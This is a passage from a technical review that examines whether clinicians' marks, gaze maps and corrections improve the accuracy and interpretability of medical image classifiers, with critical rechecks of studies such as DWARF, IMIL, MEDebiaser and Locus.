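Adding the clinicians' marks to the baseline raised AUC by 0.3 points and lowered MCC by 1.2. DWARF had the lowest F1 of the four guided versions, at 66.9 percent, compared with 67.6 for the similarity loss alone, 67.8 for GAIN and 69.4 for the hybrid. Given the variation between runs, the differences in MCC are too small to show that the marks made classification worse, but they don't support the original claim that better-aligned attention improves classification.

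The marks may have helped when the network also had the similarity loss. The hybrid's F1 and MCC were both 1.8 points higher than those of the self-supervised version, which was trained without marks, but this difference is again about as large as the variation between runs. Both versions had an AUC of 89.3, so the paper's claim that the hybrid did better on that measure is wrong. When Shu and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the two versions performed almost equally well, which suggests that resistance to noise also came from the similarity loss.

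The re-test covers DWARF's loss more than the whole system. Shu and colleagues don't mention the separate heads. A similarity loss needs the maps of all findings at once, so it doesn't fit training on one finding at a time. The re-test is also narrower, with four common findings instead of the original 13.

Shu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between interpretability and performance. They say the marks direct the network toward clinically meaningful features, but strong alignment can make its attention too rigid to work well on new images. They compare this with policy learning, a branch of machine learning in which optimizing a program too strongly for one target makes it worse overall, and researchers limit the size of each training step. They suggest adjusting the balance between the marks and the similarity loss during training, but leave that to later work.

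This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Shu and colleagues didn't vary the weight on the marks, and they show the change in the maps only with example images, not with an overlap score for each version. In one example, the baseline highlights the marked region but also the lower part of both lungs. DWARF removes some of this false highlighting but wrongly highlights the left lung. If the maps improved only a little, the small effect on classification isn't surprising.

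The similarity loss rewards maps for differing from one another, even if they are in the wrong place. An effusion map centered on the letter L would satisfy it as long as the other maps were elsewhere. The loss also discourages correct overlap, such as when fluid and collapsed lung tissue occupy the same corner of the chest. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that training without human guidance can encourage shortcut learning, and they keep the marks for that reason.

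In their slides, Shu and colleagues use the results to estimate the clinical benefit. They assume 530,000 chest operations a year in the United States, with collapsed lung tissue after 60 percent of them, and conclude that the hybrid would detect it in more than 15,900 additional patients. The hybrid's sensitivity for collapsed tissue was 0.697, compared with 0.649 for GAIN and 0.638 for KAD, and the difference from GAIN gives about 15,300 patients. More importantly, the estimate leaves out false alarms. Lowering the threshold can raise any classifier's sensitivity, so sensitivity alone doesn't show a benefit to patients.

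### Later studies and published code

In the second version of the DWARF paper, from June 2024, the code link is censored for review. The group did release code for the 2025 follow-up, which tested the design on much more data, with 627,362 training cases and 134,547 test cases from other collections. The network was trained to detect nodules and masses, effusion, and edema (fluid within the lungs).

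As a control in this follow-up, Luo and colleagues also tried random shapes in random places, which made classification worse. The experts' regions improved classification on the other collections. This suggests that the location of the marks matters, and that giving the network just any region isn't enough. But the random shapes changed in every epoch, while the experts' marks stayed fixed. One peer reviewer argued that fixed random regions would have been a fairer comparison, and was surprised that performance remained quite high with the random ones. Another noted that the paper doesn't discuss whether the differences are statistically significant.

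The follow-up mainly examined the gaps in performance between men and women and between age groups. The gaps narrowed as the share of marked training images rose to 75 percent, then widened again at 100 percent, which fits the idea that too much guidance can constrain a network. Luo and colleagues count improvements in 27 of 30 comparisons, but the figures in their table show 24. Six of those improvements are in how well the maps hit the marked region, which isn't a measure of fairness. Of the 24 comparisons that do measure the gaps, 18 showed them narrowing.

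Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarMoE*, trained the group's most recent model without any regions drawn by clinicians. They used labels for 873,000 X-rays from four collections and added components to absorb differences between the collections. On one set of boxes drawn around findings, the brightest point of the model's attention map fell inside the box 62 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for DeViDe, DWARF's starting point. The gain doesn't come from the added labels alone, because the design changed too.

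## Training loops in which a clinician corrects the model

An expert feedback loop lets a clinician respond to the network's current mistakes, whereas DWARF trains on stored outlines. Several published systems are described as expert feedback loops, but in some of them no clinician saw the model's output.

### One full round

For the X-ray with the effusion, a round could go like this:

1. A program chooses the cases. No radiologist can review 100,000 X-rays, so it picks perhaps 20, such as those where the network is least certain or most confidently wrong.
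2. The radiologist sees the prediction and its explanation. Here the network gives effusion a probability of 0.80, and the heat map highlights the letter L in the corner.
3. The radiologist makes a correction. The prediction is right but the map is wrong, so the radiologist outlines the fluid or marks the letter as irrelevant.
4. The developers retrain the network on the correction, usually starting from its current weights.
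5. They test the new version on images that nobody has corrected. The network may now ignore the letter but rely on the position of the shoulders, or it may have become worse at finding nodules. Those errors are the material for the next round.

### Turning a correction into new training images

In ordinary active learning, the user supplies only a label. In CAIPI, the model also explains its prediction, and the user checks both. Teso and Kersting described this method in a 2018 preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, and published it in 2019. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label and can ignore the explanation. If only the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts the model should not have relied on, because a label can't correct a model that already gives the right answer.

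CAIPI turns the marks into counterexamples, which are copies of the image with an irrelevant part changed and the label kept. If the user marks |C| parts and the program makes c copies for each, the training set grows by c × |C| images. Suppose the radiologist marks the letter L and a metal clip on our X-ray, and c is 5. The program adds ten copies, all labelled "effusion". In five the letter is changed or removed, and in the other five the clip is altered. A network that depended on the letter will get some of these copies wrong, so training pushes it to rely on the fluid instead.

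From the copies in this example, the network learns that an effusion without the letter is still an effusion. None of the copies shows a healthy chest with the letter, so the network could still raise a false alarm on such an X-ray. Correcting this would require adding the letter to copies of normal X-rays.

CAIPI works with any kind of model because it changes only the training data. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a second option for models with usable gradients, adding Ross and colleagues' penalty to the loss. The choice depends partly on the shortcut, since a program can easily replace a letter but not remove a rib, and a badly erased patch might become a new shortcut.

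### IMIL and the blacked-out X-rays

Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *IMIL*, tested live correction with three radiology residents at Stanford. They trained a network to recognise tuberculosis on 530 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and held back another 132 for testing. Training paused after 70 of 100 epochs, and the program picked the 20 training images that the network had misclassified with the most confidence.

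For each image, the resident saw the X-ray, the network's prediction and confidence, a heat map and the correct label. The resident then chose the relevant squares on a four-by-four grid. The program blacked out the rest and used this version in place of the original X-ray for the last 30 epochs. Each resident corrected a separate copy of the network in less than 30 minutes.

The researchers compared the results with those of an ordinary network and three automatic methods of altering training images. CutOut blacks out a random patch, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another.

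| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.832 |
| CutOut | 79.7 | 0.817 |
| CutMix | 81.2 | 0.853 |
| MixUp | 83.4 | 0.878 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6 | 0.857 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5 | 0.853 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4 | 0.858 |

All three residents' networks did better than the ordinary one, but the gain in accuracy was about three to six more correct answers on 132 test images. MixUp, which needs no clinician, had a higher AUC than any of the three and a higher accuracy than the third resident's network.

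Rao and colleagues treat CutOut as the random counterpart of the residents' choices, but it isn't a close match because CutOut is a general method for altering training images and the residents changed only 20 hard cases late in training. Blacking out random squares in the same 20 images would have shown whether the residents' knowledge mattered. Removing those images would also have been a useful test, since the network may have benefited from losing its most confusing examples.

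Blacking out squares is also a drastic correction that can mislead the network. If the resident misses the square with the disease, the network trains on an X-ray labelled "tuberculosis" that no longer shows any. The researchers told the residents to prioritise one specific region even when the network had wrongly flagged a healthy patient, although no single square shows that a chest is normal. And if most of the blacked-out images have the same label, the network could learn to predict that label from the black squares.

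### MEDebiaser and the ear doctors

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the whole image and lets the physician draw on it. The physician looks at Grad-CAM maps for a finding, draws a polygon around the right region when the map is wrong, and starts another round of training. The program then penalizes the squared difference between the map and the polygon, and adjusts the weight of this penalty to how common each finding is. It can also rank the images by how uncertain the prediction is, how spread out the map is, or how often the finding occurs with others.

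The researchers tested the training method and the live system separately. To test the training method, they used about a tenth of the American collection from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their negative X-rays. Physicians chose 100 images with a rare finding, thickening of the lung's lining, and outlined every relevant region. The researchers then trained the same network further on these images, with and without the outlines.

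| Network | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 100 images | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
| After further training, labels only | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| After further training, labels and outlines | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |

Both versions trained on the same images, but only one used the physicians' outlines, so the outlines account for the entire gain in AUC. IMIL lacks this comparison. The improved network was still poor, with 84 of every 100 alarms false. The number of images also mattered a great deal. The AUC was only 0.620 with 50 outlined images of the same finding, and 0.631 with 100 randomly chosen images.

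The gain is in doubt because the network may have trained on some of the images that the researchers later used to score it. Shi and colleagues write that the network produced maps for the validation and test images, and that the physicians chose their 100 examples from these. Training with labels alone would have had the same advantage and didn't raise the AUC, but outlines could make such images easier to memorise.

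For the live test, six ear doctors each worked with an engineer on photographs taken inside the ear. The doctors made all the corrections, and the engineers joined them only to judge the results. Each doctor completed three to five rounds and made between 18 and 49 annotations for one rare finding. In two examples, the map moved over two rounds to cover a foreign object in one ear and a strand of hair in another.

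The doctors rated the system higher than the engineers did on whether it had reduced the problems caused by rare findings, with averages of 5.67 and 4.83 out of 7. The doctors had seen the maps move toward the right places. One engineer pointed out that the accuracy measures had improved only a little, but expected larger gains with more annotations, which the study didn't test.

### Choosing the cases to correct

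IMIL picks confident errors, so it never shows the clinician an X-ray that the network classified correctly because of the letter. Choosing the least certain predictions misses it too. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, look for such cases by adding a measure of misplaced attention to the usual measure of uncertainty:

score = λ × H + (1 − λ) × D

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the network assigns all classes equal probability. D is one minus the Dice overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the region an expert marked.

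Suppose the network has to choose between two classes. It gives each class a probability of 0.5 for the first X-ray, so the uncertainty H is 0.69. Its map fits the expert's region well, so the mismatch D is 0.2. It gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the second X-ray, so H is 0.20, but its map is almost entirely in the wrong place, so D is 0.9. Uncertainty alone would select the first X-ray. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the program selects the second.

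Uddin and colleagues started with 150 random images and added 60 in each of seven rounds, for a total of 570. After each round they retrained the network, penalizing misplaced maps. The table shows accuracy and AUC in percent, averaged over five runs. The COVID-19 task was to grade severity.

| Collection | Accuracy, first 150 images | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, chosen by score | AUC, random choice | AUC, chosen by score |
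|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumors (MRI) | 45.1 | 58.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| VinDr-CXR | 34.6 | 45.5 | 52.4 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| COVID-19 (chest X-ray) | 30.3 | 38.3 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 66.9 |

The score clearly beat random choice, although the gain in AUC for brain tumors is 18.68 points in the text and 11.68 when calculated from the table. The table has no row for choosing by uncertainty alone, so the results don't show that misplaced attention adds anything to uncertainty. The researchers say that neither criterion is sufficient by itself, but they only tried values of λ from 0.3 to 0.9, so every version used both. A related study, *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), tested the two criteria separately and found that choosing by misplaced attention worked better than choosing by uncertainty.

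A model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide for choosing images. *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2024) compared it with random choice on five small medical image collections. For one network, choosing images whose two most likely classes were nearly tied raised accuracy from 79.8 to 87.8 percent on pneumonia X-rays, but lowered it from 43.8 to 40.4 percent on 3D scans of fractures.

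No clinician took part in either experiment. Parise and Mac Namee simulated the person who supplies labels, and Uddin and colleagues used annotations that experts had already drawn for public collections. The second experiment therefore did not account for the work of drawing them. The program needs an expert's region for every image in the pool before it can calculate D, so experts must mark the whole pool first. The method then saves only the labelling, which is almost no extra work because a radiologist who has outlined an effusion already knows the label.

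The measure also gives some findings high scores for reasons unrelated to the network's mistakes. Because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, D is high for a small nodule even if the map is centered on it. An X-ray with no marked region has an overlap of 0 with any map, so its D is 1, the maximum.

### Doctor-in-the-Loop and the lung cancer scans

The name of another method, *Doctor-in-the-Loop*, suggests that a doctor corrects the model. Caragliano, Ruffini and colleagues (2025) used CT scans to predict how well 64 lung cancer patients in Rome would respond to chemotherapy and radiation given before surgery. Of these patients, 27 percent had a good response, meaning that no more than 10 percent of the tumor cells were still alive when surgeons removed the tissue.

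The network trained in three stages. It first learned from the whole chest without guidance. The researchers then added a penalty for differences between its Grad-CAM map and an outline of the lungs. In the last stage, they replaced the lung outline with one of the tumor and a margin around it, which radiation oncologists had drawn to plan treatment. Physicians supplied both sets of stored outlines, but none of them saw a map or corrected a prediction during training. This is explanation-guided learning that moves from a general area to a specific one. Its practical advantage is that radiation oncologists draw the tumor region anyway.

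Dice overlap with the tumor region rose from 0.12 to 0.21 and then 0.50. Average AUC rose from 52.8 to 60.1 and then 62.9 percent, with a standard error of 7.2 points for the last figure. Guidance without the gradual stages gave an AUC of 48.0 percent for the tumor region, so the order of training may matter. These differences are uncertain because there were so few patients.

The accuracy of 73.3 percent is about what a program would achieve by predicting a poor response for every patient. One method in the comparison came close to doing this. It reached an accuracy of 71.9 percent without identifying any patient with a good response, whereas the guided network identified 46.7 percent of them.

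Caragliano and colleagues also report that the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They applied the test to the predicted probabilities, so it shows that guidance changed the predictions but not that it made them more accurate.

### Finding more cases like the ones the model got wrong

Experts can also respond to a model's errors without marking images. In *The value of convolutional neural networks-based deep learning model in differential diagnosis* (2023), Miao, Shao and colleagues trained a network to distinguish four brain diseases that look alike on MRI. After a first test, a neurologist, a neurosurgeon and a neuroradiologist reviewed the images it had misdiagnosed. The researchers then added images with similar features from a reserve of 96 patients and retrained the network.

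On 71 further patients, the retrained network was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 73 and 75 percent for two experienced neuroradiologists. But Miao and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy before the experts' review, so these results don't show how much the feedback helped. The reserve could also have added up to 40 percent more training patients, and the same number chosen at random might have helped as much.

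### Correcting a named finding

A radiologist who disagrees with a model often has a reason that doesn't fit on a map, such as "the joint space is narrower than that". Koh and colleagues (2020) made this kind of correction possible in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their network works in two stages:

image → named findings → diagnosis

The first stage estimates each finding, or concept, and the second calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. On knee X-rays, the findings included joint space narrowing and bone spurs, and the diagnosis was a grade of arthritis severity.

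Suppose the second stage calculates severity as 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs. The network estimates narrowing at 1 and spurs at 2, so the severity is 1.7. If the radiologist changes the narrowing to 3, the severity immediately becomes 3.1. In this simple example, the radiologist can see every effect of the edit.

Koh and colleagues reported that their best two-stage networks had a typical error of about 0.42 in the grade, slightly better than the 0.44 for an ordinary network. Correcting two findings per X-ray lowered the error to around 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections by inserting values that radiologists had recorded in the collection, so the lower error assumes accurate edits. A radiologist at work would also have to notice which findings were wrong.

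The benefit can be much smaller. Bunnell and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind for breast ultrasound, using radiologists' standard vocabulary for describing a lump. Correcting the model's findings raised its AUC for cancer from 0.876 to 0.885. Corrections help little if the model already estimates the findings well, or if the findings don't contain enough information to diagnose cancer.

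This kind of edit applies to one patient and leaves the weights unchanged, like the edits to the attention maps of mouth photographs in Song and colleagues' study. To make it part of a training loop, developers have to save the corrected value and retrain the first stage on it. The clinician can also correct only the findings on the list. If the network relies on the letter L to estimate joint narrowing, the radiologist can correct the number but cannot say why it was wrong.

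Parise and Mac Namee planned a model that would propose small image parts typical of a disease. Experts would accept or reject each part and edit rules such as "if part A and part B are present, but not part C, then the disease is X". They had not yet built the model or tested it with experts.

### Choosing between two reports

A model that writes reports doesn't have a single probability or map to correct, but a radiologist can compare two drafts and choose the better one. In a common training method, direct preference optimisation, the loss for one such choice is

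loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now assigns to the preferred and rejected reports, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities it assigned before this training. β sets how strongly the choice counts, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the preferred report and halved that of the rejected one, the loss is 0.63.

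Choosing between drafts takes less effort than rewriting one, but it provides less information. A radiologist may prefer a report because it mentions the effusion or because it is shorter, and the choice doesn't show which. Collecting enough choices is also expensive, so some developers do without them. Hein and colleagues (2024) ranked drafts with an automatic score based on the radiologist's original report. This still relies on a radiologist's work, but nobody reviews the drafts, so the model also learns from the scoring program's errors.

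### Clinicians' time

The ear doctors took 21 to 23 seconds per annotation on average, whether they drew rough shapes or careful ones. At that speed, 1,000 annotations would take about six hours, not counting the time to retrain the network. That may be acceptable once, but in a loop the same people have to return for every round. One of the doctors who made only 25 annotations told Shi and colleagues, "I still don't want to spend too much [time]" on the work. Another, who drew detailed outlines, expected it to become exhausting with more data.

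Selecting cases better can reduce the work, but developers and doctors may disagree about which cases deserve attention. One ear doctor said the system's ranking didn't always match clinical priorities and asked for groups of medically similar cases instead. Such groups would also make repeated mistakes easier to notice.

Rao and colleagues suggest that hospitals send a case back for training when the radiologist's final report disagrees with the model. Radiologists already write these reports, so this would take almost no extra time, but it would make the training data depend on how radiologists react to the model.

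### Forgetting earlier lessons

Retraining changes weights that the network uses to detect many findings. If developers train it for several epochs on 50 corrected effusions and nothing else, it may get better at effusions and worse at nodules, because the loss no longer measures how well it detects nodules. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The usual precaution against forgetting is to mix new cases with old ones. Miao and colleagues added their new images to the original training set, and Uddin and colleagues kept every earlier image in each round. In IMIL, the other 510 X-rays stayed in the training set. Mixing makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the corrections can still conflict with what the network learned before.

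Developers can detect forgetting only if they test every finding after every round. The main results for MEDebiaser's chest X-ray experiment give one set of figures for each version, so a decline in one of the other 13 findings could go unnoticed. Shi and colleagues recommend that, in hospital use, engineers check each physician-tuned version on held-back images before releasing it. The engineers would need to replace those images periodically, because repeatedly choosing versions by the same test gradually fits the model to that test.

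### Learning from labels the model has influenced

A feedback loop relies on the clinician's corrections being independent of the model. Suppose a network wrongly reports an effusion on 100 of 1,000 healthy chest X-rays, and radiologists, through automation bias, accept 30 of those errors. Software later extracts training labels from their reports, so 30 healthy X-rays are labelled "effusion". The network already tended to get X-rays like these wrong, and retraining on them strengthens the mistake. If the developers take their test labels from the same reports, the 30 false alarms also count as correct answers, which raises the measured specificity above the true one. The developers may then conclude that the loop is working.

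Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated a related problem with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. If a model correctly warns that a patient may die and doctors act on the warning, the patient may survive. The record then shows a survivor with signs of high risk, and a model retrained on such records links those signs less strongly to death. In the simulation, a single retraining reduced the specificity of the model for predicting death by 9 to 39 percent. The study didn't involve images, and the size of the effect depends on how often doctors are assumed to follow warnings and how well their treatment is assumed to work. But it shows that retraining on recent data can make a model worse even if every label is accurate.

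A model's output can also influence the marks clinicians make on images. In MEDebiaser, a physician who finds a map reasonable can accept it with one click, and the program saves it as a polygon for the next round. Two of the six ear doctors did this when the prediction was correct. The network then trains to reproduce its own map, including any part the doctor would not have drawn. In IMIL, the residents saw the network's heat map before they chose the relevant squares, and the map may have drawn their attention toward or away from particular areas.

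Developers can reduce the problem by using labels that don't depend on the model's output. In the brain MRI study, tissue samples confirmed the diagnosis for 436 of 480 patients. For a pleural effusion, a second radiologist could read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the model's output. Developers could also record whether the radiologist could see the output when writing each report, which would let them separate the two kinds of label before retraining.

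## Whether clinicians' guidance improves accuracy and interpretability

Outlines, gaze recordings and corrections all take clinicians' time. Developers justify using that time by claiming that guided classifiers are more accurate and easier to interpret. These claims need separate tests because either can be true without the other. Guidance could shift a network's heat map onto the fluid without improving its classifications, or improve its classifications while the heat map stays on the letter in the corner of the image.

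### What a fair test of accuracy needs

The basic comparison is to train two copies of the same network on the same images, one with the clinicians' marks and one without. If the guided copy also has a new design or extra images, those may explain any gain.

Developers need to repeat the training several times because chance affects each run's result. In the re-test of DWARF by Shu and colleagues, the marks raised AUC by only about as much as it varied between repeated runs of the same version.

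Some test images should come from a hospital that supplied no training data, because an internal test can make good guidance look useless or harmful. Guidance is meant to stop a network from using shortcuts, but shortcuts work in the hospital where the network learned them. For example, if radiographers there use a particular letter mainly on the films of very sick patients, a network that ignores the letter may score lower on that hospital's images, even if it would do better everywhere else.

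The test also needs control regions. A penalty on the heat map restricts the network, which can keep it from memorising its training images regardless of where the marks are. To check for this, developers can train copies of the network with random shapes, or a generic region such as the whole lungs, in place of the clinicians' marks. They can attribute an improvement to the location of the disease only if the network trained with the clinicians' marks outperforms these copies.

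### The red herring study

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks whose maps match the marked regions also perform better on new data. They expected a close link and found one in an artificial task. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, but a small box in a bottom corner of the training images also revealed the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, so it ranked every pair of images the wrong way round. Training that steered networks toward the crosses improved both their maps and their AUC.

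The researchers then built similar shortcuts into sets of real X-rays. For an enlarged heart, they combined a Spanish collection with an American one. The Spanish collection supplied 90 percent of the patients with the condition in training but only 10 percent in the test. To guide the model, they used a simple circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed. For pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, and the guidance regions were boxes that experts had drawn.

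They compared five ways of using the regions:

- Scrambling shuffles the pixels outside the region during training.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full and the scrambled image, and penalises differences between its internal responses.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those responses apart, while the classifier learns to fool it.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the region.
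- Ross and colleagues' method also penalises gradients outside the region, using a different formula.

Viviano and colleagues tested which areas affected the output by covering each cell of a 15 by 15 grid in turn and measuring the change. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the most influential cells and the region, divided by the total area the two cover together. All figures are averages over ten runs.

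| Training | Heart: AUC without trap | Heart: AUC with trap | Heart: overlap with trap | Pneumonia: AUC without trap | Pneumonia: AUC with trap | Pneumonia: overlap with trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Scrambling | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
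| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Guidance helped most in the pneumonia trap. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, because it relied on the direction of the beam, which indicated the wrong answer in the test. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its overlap with the experts' boxes fell by half. In the heart trap, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but scrambling gave the highest AUC with a slightly lower overlap. The AUC gains there were only 0.03 to 0.07, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 to 0.09.

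Without a trap, guidance brought no meaningful improvement and sometimes made models much worse. ActDiff lowered the AUC for detecting an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63. When the researchers allowed much smaller guidance weights, the AUC returned to 0.93, but at a weight so close to zero that the guidance had virtually no effect. For pneumonia, the AUC remained at 0.61 even with the smaller weights, compared with 0.76 for training on labels alone.

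Faulty heat maps do not seem to fully explain the weak link in the table, which uses a measure that covers parts of the image and records the output directly. The other two measures that Viviano and colleagues used, plain gradients and integrated gradients, are more open to doubt because they are close to methods that did poorly in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020). That paper compared five kinds of map on pneumonia X-rays and found that only Grad-CAM's changed greatly when the network's weights were random.

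A better explanation is that a shortcut can also lie inside the region. The direction of the beam changes the appearance of the whole chest, so a network can detect it from inside a pneumonia box. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their datasets were small and their shifts extreme. They therefore claim only that they found no relation between accuracy and well-placed maps in real X-rays.

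The study also shows how much the gains depend on tuning. The researchers chose the guidance weights using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as in the test. They then repeated the experiment with validation images that contained the same shortcut as the training set, and fixed the weight at 1 because they couldn't use such images to find the best weight. For pneumonia, the ordinary network had a validation AUC of 0.92 but a test AUC of 0.37, and the best guided network's test AUC was only 0.43. For an enlarged heart, scrambling still raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.78. To benefit from guidance, developers therefore need at least some images from a different setting, even if they don't know what the shortcut is.

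### Studies in which guidance helped

In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) created a shortcut in a COVID-19 dataset by adding a square, triangle or circle to the background of each X-ray, depending on whether the patient had COVID-19, another pneumonia or neither. Their method, ISNet, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network to divide its score among the pixels. During training, ISNet penalises relevance assigned to pixels outside the lungs. The table gives the average F1 over the three classes when the test images had the same shapes as in training, no shapes, or shapes associated with the wrong class.

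| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |

The shapes had no effect on ISNet but did affect GAIN, which penalises misplaced Grad-CAM maps. Ross and colleagues' penalty reduced the effect of the shapes, but the resulting classifier was weak. Even when methods use the same regions, the result depends heavily on which heat map the training penalises. An ordinary network never exposed to the shapes scored only 0.546, so restricting ISNet to the lungs may also have removed shortcuts already in the dataset.

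Bassi and colleagues report that ISNet also beat every method in their comparison on external X-rays without planted shapes. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* reports a similar result with a simpler method. A network given only the lungs was 4.7 percent more accurate on an external test than one given the whole image. Both results are good evidence for excluding the background when developers have mixed data from different hospitals. But both methods used generic lung outlines, which software can draw, so the results don't show that a radiologist's mark around each finding would help further.

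Other studies report gains from human attention on data without a planted shortcut. In *Follow My Eye* (2022), gaze maps produced statistically significant improvements in several network designs at every training set size from 200 to 1,000 images. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues penalised networks for using regions that people had not considered important. They report higher accuracy on chest X-rays and in two tasks outside medicine, and say that guided networks needed significantly less data. Guidance may help more when there are few training images, although Agnihotri and colleagues found no clear gain in AUC from gaze with about 1,000 X-rays.

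### Badly placed regions and generic anatomy

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) offers a rough version of the control with wrong regions. It compares three ways of training six network designs on breast ultrasound images: with outlines of the lesions, with regions from CLIP (a general-purpose model that links images to text), and with labels alone. The networks' maps overlapped the lesions by 34 to 43 percent after training on the outlines, but by only 2 to 3 percent after training on CLIP's regions.

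Accuracy differed far less. Averaged over the six designs, the outlines gave about 5.6 percentage points more than labels alone, but only 1.8 points more than CLIP's regions. Most of the gain over labels alone therefore also appeared with CLIP's regions, even though the maps were then almost entirely in the wrong place. Much of that gain came from two designs that did unusually badly with labels alone. CLIP's regions weren't random, so they aren't a pure control, but Hundal and colleagues also conclude that the main benefit of guidance may be better attention rather than much better accuracy.

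Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, compared a generic region with radiologists' regions. Their method, Locus, asks a general segmentation model to find the relevant anatomy, such as the lungs, and applies a mild penalty:

penalty = max(0, average attention outside − average attention inside)

If the average is 0.5 outside the lungs and 0.3 inside, the penalty is 0.2. If the inside average is higher, the penalty is 0, so the network can still use the rest of the image.

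Hossain and colleagues tested three network designs on each of six kinds of medical image. Locus was more accurate than the method that used radiologists' regions in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Compared with labels alone, the method with radiologists' regions was more accurate in eight cases, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in two. That method also trained the network to classify from a few examples per class, so these results don't isolate the effect of the regions. Hossain and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between runs. In a separate test on breast ultrasound, their best result was 87.76 percent, compared with 86.73 percent for labels alone, a difference equal to one image in a test set of 98.

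Neither study used images from an outside hospital. Faruqui and Dubey trained and tested on a single collection. Hossain and colleagues did too, but they also blurred the test X-rays, added noise, and changed their brightness and contrast. Locus stayed more accurate than ordinary training on these altered images, but the alterations don't reproduce the differences in patients, scanners and practices between hospitals. In Luo and colleagues' 2025 follow-up to DWARF, experts' regions improved classification on other collections. This was closer to a fair test, but its control with random shapes was flawed. There is therefore very little recent evidence that clinicians' marks help in a new hospital.

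### Why a better-placed map proves little

The claim that clinicians' guidance improves interpretability usually rests on a nearly circular measurement. Developers penalise a network when its Grad-CAM map extends outside the radiologist's box, then report that more of the highlighting falls inside the boxes on new X-rays. This shows that the network learned to place its maps correctly on new images, but because training rewarded that placement, it doesn't establish that the prediction depends on the boxed area or that the map helps a doctor.

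Covering the fluid and then the letter L would show whether the prediction depends on the boxed area. Researchers can test the same thing on a larger scale with planted shapes, as Bassi and colleagues did. They can also draw the maps with a method not used in training, which at least shows whether the improvement is limited to the kind of map the network learned to adjust.

Hundal and colleagues tested the maps' faithfulness. They removed pixels from each image in order of their brightness on the map and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence. They also started from a blank image and restored pixels in the same order. With guidance from outlines, the area under the confidence curve was 39 percent smaller for removal and 35 percent larger for restoration than with CLIP's regions. Both changes suggest that the maps highlighted pixels that mattered to the network's output, so guidance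 can improve faithfulness as well as alignment. The combined figures also include photographs of pets and flowers, so they don't show how large the effect was for ultrasound.

A faithful map may still not help doctors make a diagnosis. Testing whether it does requires a reader study in which doctors interpret the same images with the same predictions, but see a guided map, an unguided map or no map. Some of the predictions must be wrong, and the study should measure how many diagnoses the doctors get right. Asking doctors which map they prefer, as the DWARF study did, can't replace this test.

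Guidance could even make a map less useful to doctors. Suppose a network wrongly reports an effusion because of the letter L. An unguided map highlights the letter, and the radiologist rejects the result. If the network has learned to produce plausible maps but still uses the letter, the map highlights the base of the lung and makes the same error look well founded. DeGrave and colleagues found their shortcuts partly because the maps looked wrong. Training that corrects the map but leaves the network reliant on shortcuts removes this warning.

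### Signals that radiologists do not see

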